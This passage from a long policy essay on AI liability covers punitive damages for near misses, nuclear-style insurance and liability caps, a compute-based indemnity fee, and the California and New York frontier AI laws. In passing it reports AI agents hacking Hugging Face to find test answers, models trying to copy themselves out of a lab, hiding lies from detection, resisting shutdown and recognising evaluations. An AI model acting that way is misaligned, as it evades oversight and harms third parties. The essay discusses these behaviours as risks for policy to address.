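State law also requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Roughly, a developer is reckless if it knows about a serious risk and goes ahead when even a normally careless firm would not. Weil wants punitive damages to apply to careful developers too, since compensation alone deters them too little whatever their state of mind. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made the general version of this argument decades ago, and courts did not follow them. Weil told AXRP that nobody should expect courts to follow him either. He acknowledged that many people see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, and that it is odd to express disapproval of a firm that did nothing wrong. He relies mainly on legislation, because a state legislature can abolish the recklessness requirement, though not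 the constitutional limits.

### Asking a jury to price extinction

Weil concedes that estimating the risk is very hard, but argues that every programme for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of it. He thinks a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because the system has already failed in a revealing way. The jury would hear experts for both sides and decide what a reasonable developer would have thought the risk was when it deployed the system, with the details of the failure as evidence.

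His first reply is only partly right. A regulator who requires a $2 million test needs to believe that the risk justifies that cost. A jury has to put a number on the risk, and the defendant pays in proportion to it. If one expert says 0.2% and another says 0.002%, the developer owes $2 billion or $20 million, depending on which expert the jury believes. Jurors who have just heard about sick patients may also find it hard to forget that the system failed.

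Weil told AXRP that juries can be quite inaccurate as long as they do not consistently err in one direction, because a developer responds to the award it expects. This works if the developer can pay every award, but random errors reduce deterrence when some awards are more than it can pay. For example, if a developer with $50 billion faces equal chances of a $1 billion award and a $99 billion award, the average award is $50 billion. Even if that is the correct amount, the developer expects to pay only $25.5 billion, because it cannot pay more than it has.

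The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Under his formula, damages increase with each item that applies from a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, because it gives every item the same weight, and that many items are matters of degree. Weil's own formula follows the actual risk more closely, but its inputs are much harder to estimate.

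Extinction is especially hard to value. In almost every US state, Weil explained, wrongful-death law does not compensate for the dead person's own loss of life. The family can sue for its own losses, but a quick and painless extinction would leave no family, so damages under a literal reading of the law would be zero. He does not think a court that accepted the rest of his argument would read the law that literally, but he would like statutes to include the value of people's lives to themselves.

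That correction creates the opposite problem. At $13 million each, eight billion lives are worth $104,000 trillion, so a one-in-a-million risk of losing them all has an expected cost of $104 billion, which few developers could pay. The near-miss charge works best when the worst outcome is uninsurable but the developer can still pay the expected cost. Weil accepts that his proposal would not work for a system with, say, a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the punitive award would itself be uncollectable.

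### Disasters without warning

Weil also concedes that his proposal does not work well if near misses are unlikely. Developers and insurers who are confident that a system will either operate safely or cause a catastrophe have little reason to fear punitive damages, so other policies would be needed. He sees no strong reason to think this situation is likely. The proposal does not require many near misses to occur, and ideally none would, because developers who expected to pay for them would prevent them.

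Near misses seem to happen. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models, while looking for answers to a test. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim and could in principle sue. But if a model tries to copy itself out of a laboratory and the staff stop it, nobody outside is injured, so nobody can sue. Some of the most informative near misses would therefore never reach a court, but a duty to report incidents would cover them.

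A developer might also suppress small failures without reducing the large risk. For example, training a system not to tell clumsy lies might leave one that lies only when it predicts it will not be caught. Under the formula, preventing only some of the small failures does not reduce the total damages. If the developer in the clinical-trial case prevents half the injuries but does nothing about the possible catastrophe, the 50 remaining plaintiffs receive $40 million each and the total is still $2 billion. But if it prevents all the injuries, it pays nothing, even though the catastrophe is as likely as before.

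Weil told AXRP that this possibility worries him. Elasticity cannot solve the problem, because it only divides the damages among cases that exist. Somebody would have to examine the system before deployment. To give insurers a reason to do so, Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. He concedes that this is partly ex ante regulation.

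### Whether tort law should lead

In an article published in May 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues treat tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists and to supplement it afterwards. They would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. Weil, who replied that August, wants liability to be the main tool, with regulation filling the gaps.

Part of the disagreement is about what regulators and developers know. Weil argues that regulators understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that rules cannot make a very capable system safe when nobody knows how to build one safely. Regulators can require established precautions, but a developer that has to pay for the risk has a reason to look for new ones or wait for better methods. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that liability adapts more easily than regulation, and that lobbyists may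 find many courts harder to influence than one agency.

They have a good objection, though, to relying on developers' own judgment. A developer that underestimates the danger of its model will also underestimate the damages, so the firms most eager to release may be the most wrong about the risk. Weil again answers with compulsory insurance, since insurers are cautious by profession. The critics also point out that lawsuits can take years or decades and that most viable claims settle before judgment, which leaves judges few chances to develop the law. Weil agrees that litigation may be too slow and says a legislature should set the rules in advance. His alternative to regulation therefore also needs a new statute, which many of the same politicians would have to approve.

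The two sides also disagree about whether subsidies can keep liability from discouraging innovation. AI benefits many people who do not pay for it, so a developer that pays for all the harm but captures only part of the benefit may innovate too little. Weil would correct this with grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan answers with the case of a user who asks for code that an attacker could also use. A developer strictly liable for any misuse has a strong reason to refuse, even if the user is probably harmless, and a general subsidy does not change that. The subsidy would have to reward providing that specific capability in those circumstances, which no government is likely to manage.

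Ramakrishnan also revives the point that a developer's limited assets weaken strict liability more than negligence. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. The first carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The second is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the second because it would lose everything in either disaster. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the first because a jury might accept that choice as reasonable care.

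This is a strong argument against strict liability alone, but Weil's punitive damages would partly address it. The expected harm is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the other, so a developer that expected to pay those sums in a near-miss case would have a reason to prefer the safer one.

Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a model. He argues that a court can find a firm negligent for doing something at all if nobody can do it without an unreasonably large risk to others. If judges accept this, negligence law would close much of the gap that Weil wants strict liability to fill, although plaintiffs would still have to persuade a jury that the release was unreasonable.

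Weil himself lists several dangers that liability would not address. It may not reach foreign developers, and it would not work well if a government took over the AI companies. It also does not cover the indirect effects of competition. For example, if Meta published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI then rushed to release something harmful, no court would hold Meta responsible.

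Liability is probably the better tool for risks that show up in smaller accidents, but the case for regulation is stronger for extinction risk. Punitive damages for near misses depend on a warning, a surviving defendant and a jury that can price the risk, and for the most dangerous systems, at least one of these is most likely to be missing.

### Developers' own warnings as evidence

In September 2026, journalists saw the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering. The company told investors that its technology poses "existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic filed a public version with similar wording in October, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already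 signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. A victim's lawyer could try to use these statements in court.

Such warnings would help most with foreseeability. A developer normally does not have to pay for harm it could not have foreseen. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that companies' acknowledgement of serious misuse risks tends to support a finding that misuse was foreseeable. Weil similarly told AXRP that Sam Altman could hardly claim not to have foreseen misalignment.

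It is hard to decide how specific the warning has to be. Courts usually require the general type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. A judge may find "AI might end humanity" too general to apply to a fraudulent drug trial. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic also gave more specific warnings in its prospectus, including that its models might resist shutdown and "conceal or manipulate information". Those warnings would help the plaintiffs in Weil's example more than the word "existential" would.

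Recklessness is harder to prove. The prospectus is evidence that Anthropic knew of the danger and knew its tests were imperfect. It says that models may recognise an evaluation, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A plaintiff's lawyer could also cite Anthropic's statement that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. The company would reply that it was not reckless, because it tested its models, disclosed the problem and built safeguards. Ramakrishnan thinks punitive damages might well be appropriate if a developer released a model knowing of a highly significant risk of the behaviour that caused the harm. A general warning about advanced AI does not prove that a developer knew of such a risk in a particular model.

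Investors can sue over risks that a company failed to mention, so companies list many risks in their prospectuses. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complains that existential risk appears only briefly in the filing and that Anthropic plays the danger down. A jury would probably learn more about what the company believed from internal test results and messages between engineers than from the filing.

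Using warnings as evidence could also discourage companies from giving them. Suppose one developer tests its model thoroughly and publishes the alarming results, while another with an identical model runs few tests and says there is nothing to worry about. The first has given plaintiffs evidence to use against it. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect of liability in general, because society depends on developers to find and disclose the risks of their own systems. Weil's proposal would reduce the problem by removing the need to prove recklessness, but would not eliminate it, since a jury estimating *N* would still ask what the developer knew or should have known. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures require companies to investigate and document risks, so that companies can't choose to stay quiet.

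### Strict-liability bills

Rhode Island's Senate considered a strict-liability bill in 2025. It would have made developers of advanced models liable to people other than the model's users when the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if a human did it. Because the bill used human conduct as the standard, it did not have to list which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. The bill did not become law, and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that ordinary negligence was still the only kind of tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers.

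A proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation also threatened state bills. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, June 2025) argued against the moratorium, in response to Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who thought that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model strict-liability bill for legislators to adapt. Victims could sue frontier developers, individually or as a class, within six years of discovering the injury. State attorneys general could seek civil penalties. Developers could not force victims into private arbitration or use contracts to make other companies pay their damages. Negligence and product liability claims would remain available. The institute argued for strict liability on consumer-protection grounds in 2022, but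 its case now starts from the danger of catastrophe "on a mass scale".

Weil told AXRP that legislatures rarely make it easier to sue and that many of the state legislators he had spoken to were afraid of opposing the technology lobby. He hopes for a moment when politicians are seriously considering bans or pauses, because making developers pay for the harm they cause would then look moderate. Even then, strict liability alone would not stop Ramakrishnan's developer from choosing the $5 trillion risk. A state would also need Weil's punitive damages or a safety rule to change that choice.

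## Insurance, liability caps and the state as insurer, 2024 to 2026

In the 1950s, US firms were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because one accident could cost more than they owned. Insurers could not predict the damage, and the federal government did not want to accept unlimited liability for a private industry. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor owners to carry insurance and caps their liability. AI developers now face the same judgment-proof problem, and since 2024 several researchers have proposed similar arrangements for AI.

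### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for an accident

Reactor owners take on all liability to the public for a nuclear accident, and after a severe release of radiation they must waive most of their legal defences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), two layers of coverage pay for the damage. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers sell. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million, which brings the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) gives the same limits and an average annual premium of about $1.5 million per site.

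If an accident at one reactor did $10 billion of damage to the public, the site's insurers would pay the first $0.5 billion. The owners of the 95 reactors would share the other $9.5 billion, which comes to $100 million per reactor. They pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so the victims might wait just over four years for the last of the money. The table shows how the layers would divide the cost of this accident and three others.

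| Damage to the public | Site's insurers | All reactor owners together | Share per reactor | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $0.4 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $100 million | $0 |
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $165.9 million | $33.7 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $165.9 million | $983.7 billion |

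The owners owe nothing above the limit. Congress would decide whether to pay the remaining victims, and the Act does not specify a source for the money.

The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same share of the damages as every other reactor owner. That owner also loses its plant, but the damages give it little reason to be more careful. Because all owners pay for an accident at any reactor, each has a reason to worry about the others.

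The second layer has never paid out. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost the insurance pools about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public and required money from the Japanese government. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the US liability limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

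### Compulsory insurance for insurable catastrophes

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for AI catastrophes small enough to insure. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define these by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the target, such as critical infrastructure. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not the business that used its model. This keeps insurers from paying for the same accident under several policies. The system would also cap damages and require developers to carry insurance.

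Trout argues that a liability cap can make a developer pay for more of the risk than it does now, even though it limits liability, because the developer's limited assets already act as a cap. This requires the law to set the cap well above those assets and make the developer insure up to it. The table applies this to the invented developer with $50 billion in assets and a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm, assuming that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay.

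| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost | Share of the $10 billion expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| No cap and no insurance | $0.5 billion | 5% |
| Cap of $16.3 billion, as for one reactor accident | $0.16 billion | 1.6% |
| Cap of $200 billion with compulsory insurance | $2 billion | 20% |

Setting the cap at the nuclear dollar figure would make this developer less careful, because the cap would be lower than the developer's assets. With a $200 billion cap, it would buy the $0.4 billion precaution that it refused under strict liability alone, because halving the risk would cut its premium by $1 billion.

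Trout thinks that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful, and that AI's benefits to society justify keeping premiums affordable. The first claim is doubtful. If a precaution that halves the risk costs $2 billion, the developer will refuse it under a $200 billion cap but buy it under any cap above $400 billion. Trout may be right that no such precaution is available, but he gives no evidence about what precautions cost. Less development may also be the right result, because the developer's $3 billion project is still profitable after a $2 billion premium even though its expected harm is $10 billion.

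His case for compulsory insurance is stronger. Like Weil, he expects it to correct developers that underestimate the danger, because their premiums would depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk. Insurance also gives the insurer a reason to supervise. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells liability cover to US reactors, sends its own engineers to inspect them. A second insurer, which the utilities own jointly, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares safety practices. When one utility's chief executive ignored the institute's warnings, it sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to his dismissal.

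Trout expects AI insurers to monitor developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter regulation. Competing insurers often avoid such spending because their rivals benefit too, but he thinks AI insurers would have to pool their money to cover a catastrophe. He does not claim they could replace regulators.

### A fee for uninsurable risk

Trout proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program for disasters too large for any insurer to cover, including existential ones. The government would indemnify developers, taking over their liability in return for a fee on each large training run. The fee would depend on "effective compute", the number of computing operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In the example, an $8 billion fee for the $800 billion of harm above the insurance cap would raise the developer's cost to the full $10 billion.

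An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate how bad each disaster would be. The probabilities would come from a regular survey, perhaps yearly, with questions such as how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a given disaster within a given time. If the agency put the harm from a disaster at $10 trillion and the survey put its probability at 0.01%, the fee would be $1 billion.

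The respondents would be mostly independent experts, but developers would have to take part because they know things that outsiders don't. Since nobody can check the answers against actual disasters, Trout would reward respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than predicted.

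Suppose respondents predict, on average, that 25% of them will say the risk is above 0.1%, and 40% actually do. That answer scores the natural logarithm of 40/25, or +0.47. The opposite answer scores −0.22, because 60% gave it and the average prediction was 75%. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than people who don't hold it do, so each respondent does best by answering honestly, as long as most of the others are honest.

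A developer still has a reason to understate the risk, because it pays the fee. Trout suggests making the rewards very large, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. With the second option, a developer might exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. Trout would also fine collusion and reward whistleblowers.

The method rewards panel members for honest estimates, but honest estimates can still be wrong. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert's estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the median superforecaster's. Those estimates covered the whole century rather than one training run, but a similar gap would make the fee about eight times higher if the agency surveyed AI experts instead of superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to relying on such estimates applies fully to this method.

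Trout prefers the fee to Weil's punitive damages, partly because punitive damages raise constitutional problems and depend on near misses. He also thinks courts would estimate the risk case by case, without much of the available information, and that a developer might decide good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. Developers would learn in advance from the survey questions which dangers they need to reduce.

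Another advantage of the fee for extinction risk is that it is due before the training run. A developer that cannot pay cannot train the model, so inability to pay no longer weakens the deterrent. The agency's valuation could then amount to a ban. A fee of $104 billion, the expected cost of a one-in-a-million extinction risk, would be more than most developers could pay.

The main weakness is that the fee is tied to compute. Trout criticises the indemnity fees the government once charged nuclear plants because they depended only on maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to take other precautions. A fee that depends only on compute has the same fault, because two developers who train models of the same size pay the same even if only one uses safer methods. Trout mentions individual fees, which would solve this, but the experts would then need to know how each developer works.

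Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research through Quadratic Financing, which gives more public money to projects with several private backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the total is $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is $16 million and the government adds $12 million. This favours research that many developers find useful, but developers can exploit the formula by secretly funding each other's projects. Trout acknowledges that both mechanisms need more testing.

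### Safety certificates in exchange for a cap

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, would use a cap as a reward. A federal body would certify developers that document their safety work properly, and certified developers would have limited liability. (Lawmakers considered related exchanges in 2025 and 2026.)

The proposed standards for these documents come from several industries. Before Fukushima, Japan's nuclear operators followed formal procedures while avoiding "uncomfortable knowledge", so Kierans and colleagues want developers to show that they looked for problems and explain the risks they accepted. Aviation rules require software makers to document their work throughout a program's life, which lets outsiders check it. In health care, courts struggle to tell a doctor's mistake from a fault in an AI system, and records of how the developer built the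 system would help. Developers could report flaws the way the cybersecurity industry does, but a patch may not be enough for a model that has learned to help design a biological weapon, and the developer might have to retrain it.

Kierans and colleagues also want developers to be liable for harm that other people do with their models, as nuclear operators are if poor security lets someone else cause an accident. They argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force. In 1932 a US court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio, even though most tugs did not have one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. A court might similarly expect an AI developer to have a plan for halting dangerous projects, because the US standards institute NIST recommends having one. A victim would still have to prove that the missing plan caused the harm.

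The cap is harder to justify. It attracts a developer only if it is lower than what the developer could otherwise lose, so a $200 billion cap is worth nothing to a developer with $50 billion in assets and no duty to insure. A $10 billion cap would attract that developer, but it reduces the expected payment in the example from $0.5 billion to $0.1 billion, so the certified safety measures have to make up for the lost deterrence. The Price-Anderson Act is also a poor precedent for a voluntary exchange, because nobody can operate a commercial reactor without a federal licence.

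### Cross-border harm and compensation funds

A national scheme may not help victims in other countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. A patient harmed by the chatbot's advice can probably sue the local company, but it may be a start-up with few assets, and the American developer's liability is unsettled.

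Nuclear treaties handle cross-border accidents by making the reactor's operator liable and sending claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The Paris Convention and its supplement provide at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million at the national level and €300 million from the member states together. The total is about a tenth of the Price-Anderson limit. The Vienna Convention lets each country set its own amount. Until the late 1980s the two systems were separate, so an accident in one group of countries did not automatically create liability to victims in the other. Governments also argued over whether countries with few or no reactors should help pay for accidents elsewhere.

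Tran expects similar disputes over AI. Most countries have no frontier developer, and poorer ones may be unable to afford the minimum cover. Choosing the liable party is also harder, because many companies may adapt one model before it reaches the public. Rivalry between the United States and China makes a treaty less likely, and Tran does not propose a specific institution.

Compensation funds pay victims without deciding who was at fault. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove that anyone had been careless, even in war zones and countries with weak courts. A fund for AI could pay victims who know that AI harmed them but cannot show which company was responsible.

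Tran's main doubt is about public money. Governments had a clear reason to support vaccination, whereas AI companies mostly develop their products for profit, and a public fund would leave taxpayers with the losses. A levy on developers would answer this objection, but if careful and careless developers paid the same levy, the fund would compensate victims without deterring carelessness.

### Reactors and AI models

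One objection to the nuclear analogy is that insurers know much more about reactors than about AI. They have decades of records, and engineers know how to build an acceptably safe reactor. Trout replies that the risks of AI look about as large and uncertain as those of nuclear power did when it was new. The history partly supports him, since insurers began in 1957 with little experience and still offered $50 million to $65 million of cover, with a federal guarantee above that. An insurance scheme can therefore start without a record of past losses, although its early premiums will be partly guesswork.

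The lack of a known safe design is a more serious problem. A nuclear inspector can compare a plant with an approved design and tell the owner what to fix. Kierans and colleagues point out that AI models may develop capabilities nobody foresaw and can be dangerous during development, before there is a finished product to certify. An insurer that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one has to charge the same premium for both, which gives developers little reason to take care. Unlike a reactor, which stays in one place, a stolen or escaped model can be copied, so the insurer cannot easily limit its exposure to one accident.

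The nuclear pool also depends on having many members. Ninety-five reactors can share $15.8 billion at $165.9 million each. If five AI developers shared $200 billion the same way, each would owe $40 billion, and one accident might bankrupt all of them.

Critics see the nuclear industry's liability cap as a subsidy, because an owner that does not pay for the worst accidents can sell electricity for less than its full cost to society. Supporters answer that victims get a reliable source of money, possibly faster than through ordinary lawsuits. Both can be right, since the scheme could reliably compensate victims of a $10 billion accident and still spare the owner much of the cost of a $90 billion one. Trout wants his indemnity programme to have an expiry date or to shift more of the risk to developers over time. The federal authority to cover new reactors under Price-Anderson also has an expiry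 date, but Congress has extended it five times, most recently to the end of 2065.

### What insurers sold and excluded in 2025 and 2026

The AI insurance market is tiny compared with the sums in these proposals. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Trout's $200 billion is 4,000 times as much. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS.

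For ordinary businesses that use AI, the main change was the spread of insurance exclusions for AI claims. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US state regulators for permission to exclude such claims from corporate liability policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard forms that most US commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest of these removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and injuries such as defamation. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

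Insurers have retreated less than these filings suggest, because an insurer can file an exclusion without using it. AIG said it had no plans to implement its own, and Bloomberg Law described the rollout so far as limited. The insurance broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk is in policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Many businesses may therefore still be covered, but they may have to go to court to find out.

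Some insurers added cover for AI, including CFC, which did so in seven of its product lines in June 2026. Beazley asks customers how they govern their use of AI before it will insure them. Bloomberg Law warns that some specialised policies cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Both kinds of policy could fail to cover harm caused by an AI agent that escaped its restrictions.

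Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They are more worried about a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), describes a severe event with about $100 billion in direct losses. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and AIUC sells AI insurance. Trout now works there, though he wrote his 2024 papers as an independent researcher. According to GovAI's page on the study, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates.

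After the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, US insurers restricted terrorism cover until the government agreed to share the risk. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI, with layers like those of the Price-Anderson Act. It also recommends a national database of AI incidents and licensed inspectors, so that insurers can learn which customers are careful. CSIS mainly worries that a lack of insurance will slow AI adoption, whereas Trout wants the state to charge developers enough to make them cautious. A backstop without a risk-based fee would make dangerous projects cheaper.

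## Catastrophe thresholds in the first frontier AI laws, 2024 to 2025

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions before training a model, rather than to insure against a catastrophe. Fortune (2024) reported vocal opposition from Silicon Valley, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law.

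The first frontier AI laws use a catastrophe threshold, a number of casualties or dollars of damage, rather than the risk of extinction. A law against causing extinction would be hard to apply because nobody can prove beforehand how likely extinction is. The table compares the four texts.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that brings a model under the law | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
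| Developers with the main duties | Anyone who trains such a model | Those that have spent over $100 million on such training | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Casualties | "Mass casualties" | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
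| Damage | $500 million or more | $1 billion or more | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Legal, with disclosure | Legal, with disclosure |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
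| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of the cost of training compute | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

In all four, the state attorney general sues for these penalties. None gives victims a new right to sue, but all leave existing claims, such as negligence, in place.

### What SB 1047 would have added to negligence

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Negligence law already requires reasonable care, and SB 1047 differed mainly in timing. A negligence claim needs somebody who has suffered harm, whereas SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training began, to have cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut down the model and every copy it controlled. If a developer had started training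 without a way to shut the model down, the Attorney General could have asked a court to intervene before anybody was hurt.

Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026 it would have needed an annual independent audit. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model, and be able to shut down that computing power.

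SB 1047 would also have made reasonable care easier to judge. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to work out what the developer should have done, often without seeing its records. Under the bill, a court would have had the developer's safety protocol, tests and audits. It could have considered four factors, none of them conclusive: how good the protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated its risks.

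Two of the bill's provisions addressed developers that could not or would not pay. A court could hold a group of related companies liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. The bill also voided contracts that shifted liability under it to a model's users. Shavell had listed making parent companies liable as one remedy for the judgment-proof problem.

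The bill did little to tie what developers would pay to the size of a possible catastrophe. Its main penalty covered violations that harmed people or property or posed an "imminent risk or threat to public safety", so it could apply to a near miss. But the penalty depended on the cost of training, so a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power would have paid at most $100 million for a first violation. Weil's formula produces $2 billion in his clinical-trial example. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, but only under California's existing rules for them.

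### The case for and against the duty

The best argument for the duty of reasonable care is that a court could have stopped a dangerous release before anyone was harmed. The duty would also have added little to the obligations of a careful developer, which already had to take reasonable care under ordinary law. Because "reasonable" has no fixed content, the standard would have become stricter as safety methods improved, without a new statute.

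That flexibility is also the main objection to the reasonable care standard. If nobody knows how to make a very capable model safe, neither a developer nor a judge can say in advance what reasonable care requires. A developer could have matched the practices of all its competitors and still lost in court. The comparison with competitors could also have excused low standards if all developers were equally careless. A court can reject an industry's habits, as in the 1932 tugboat case, but such a ruling is hard to predict.

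Developers that publish their models for anyone to download had a further reason to object, because the safety protocol had to address what other people might do to the model, including removing its safeguards. Once a model is published, its developer cannot monitor users or withdraw access, as a company that keeps its model on its own servers can. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, but the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk had no similar limit. Whether that was a defect depends on the model. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, being unable to recall it is a good reason not to publish it.

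### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. He did not mention liability or the duty of reasonable care.

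He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

The blogger Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found the objection about small models hard to believe, because it implies that Newsom vetoed the bill for not going far enough. If the largest models are dangerous, a law that covers only them is still better than no law. But Newsom had a point that the threshold could become outdated. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law, but the $100 million minimum cost was fixed apart from inflation. Suppose a dangerous model cost $200 million to train in 2024 and the cost of matching it halved every year. By 2026 an equally dangerous model would have cost $50 million to train, and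 the agency could not have brought it under the law.

His point about settings is weaker because, like IBM's proposal at the 2023 Senate hearing, it doesn't account for models that escape before anybody uses them. The "basic functions" a model performs for most customers are also a poor guide to what it would do with access to a power grid.

### Why SB 53 relies on disclosure

SB 53 is largely a way to collect the evidence Newsom had asked for. A working group on frontier models reported to him in June 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, and the bill was an attempt to put those recommendations into law.

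Legislators explain in the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all report consistently or in enough detail. Requiring disclosure therefore adds little burden for the most careful companies. The state also does not need to know how to make a model safe to require a developer to describe its practices.

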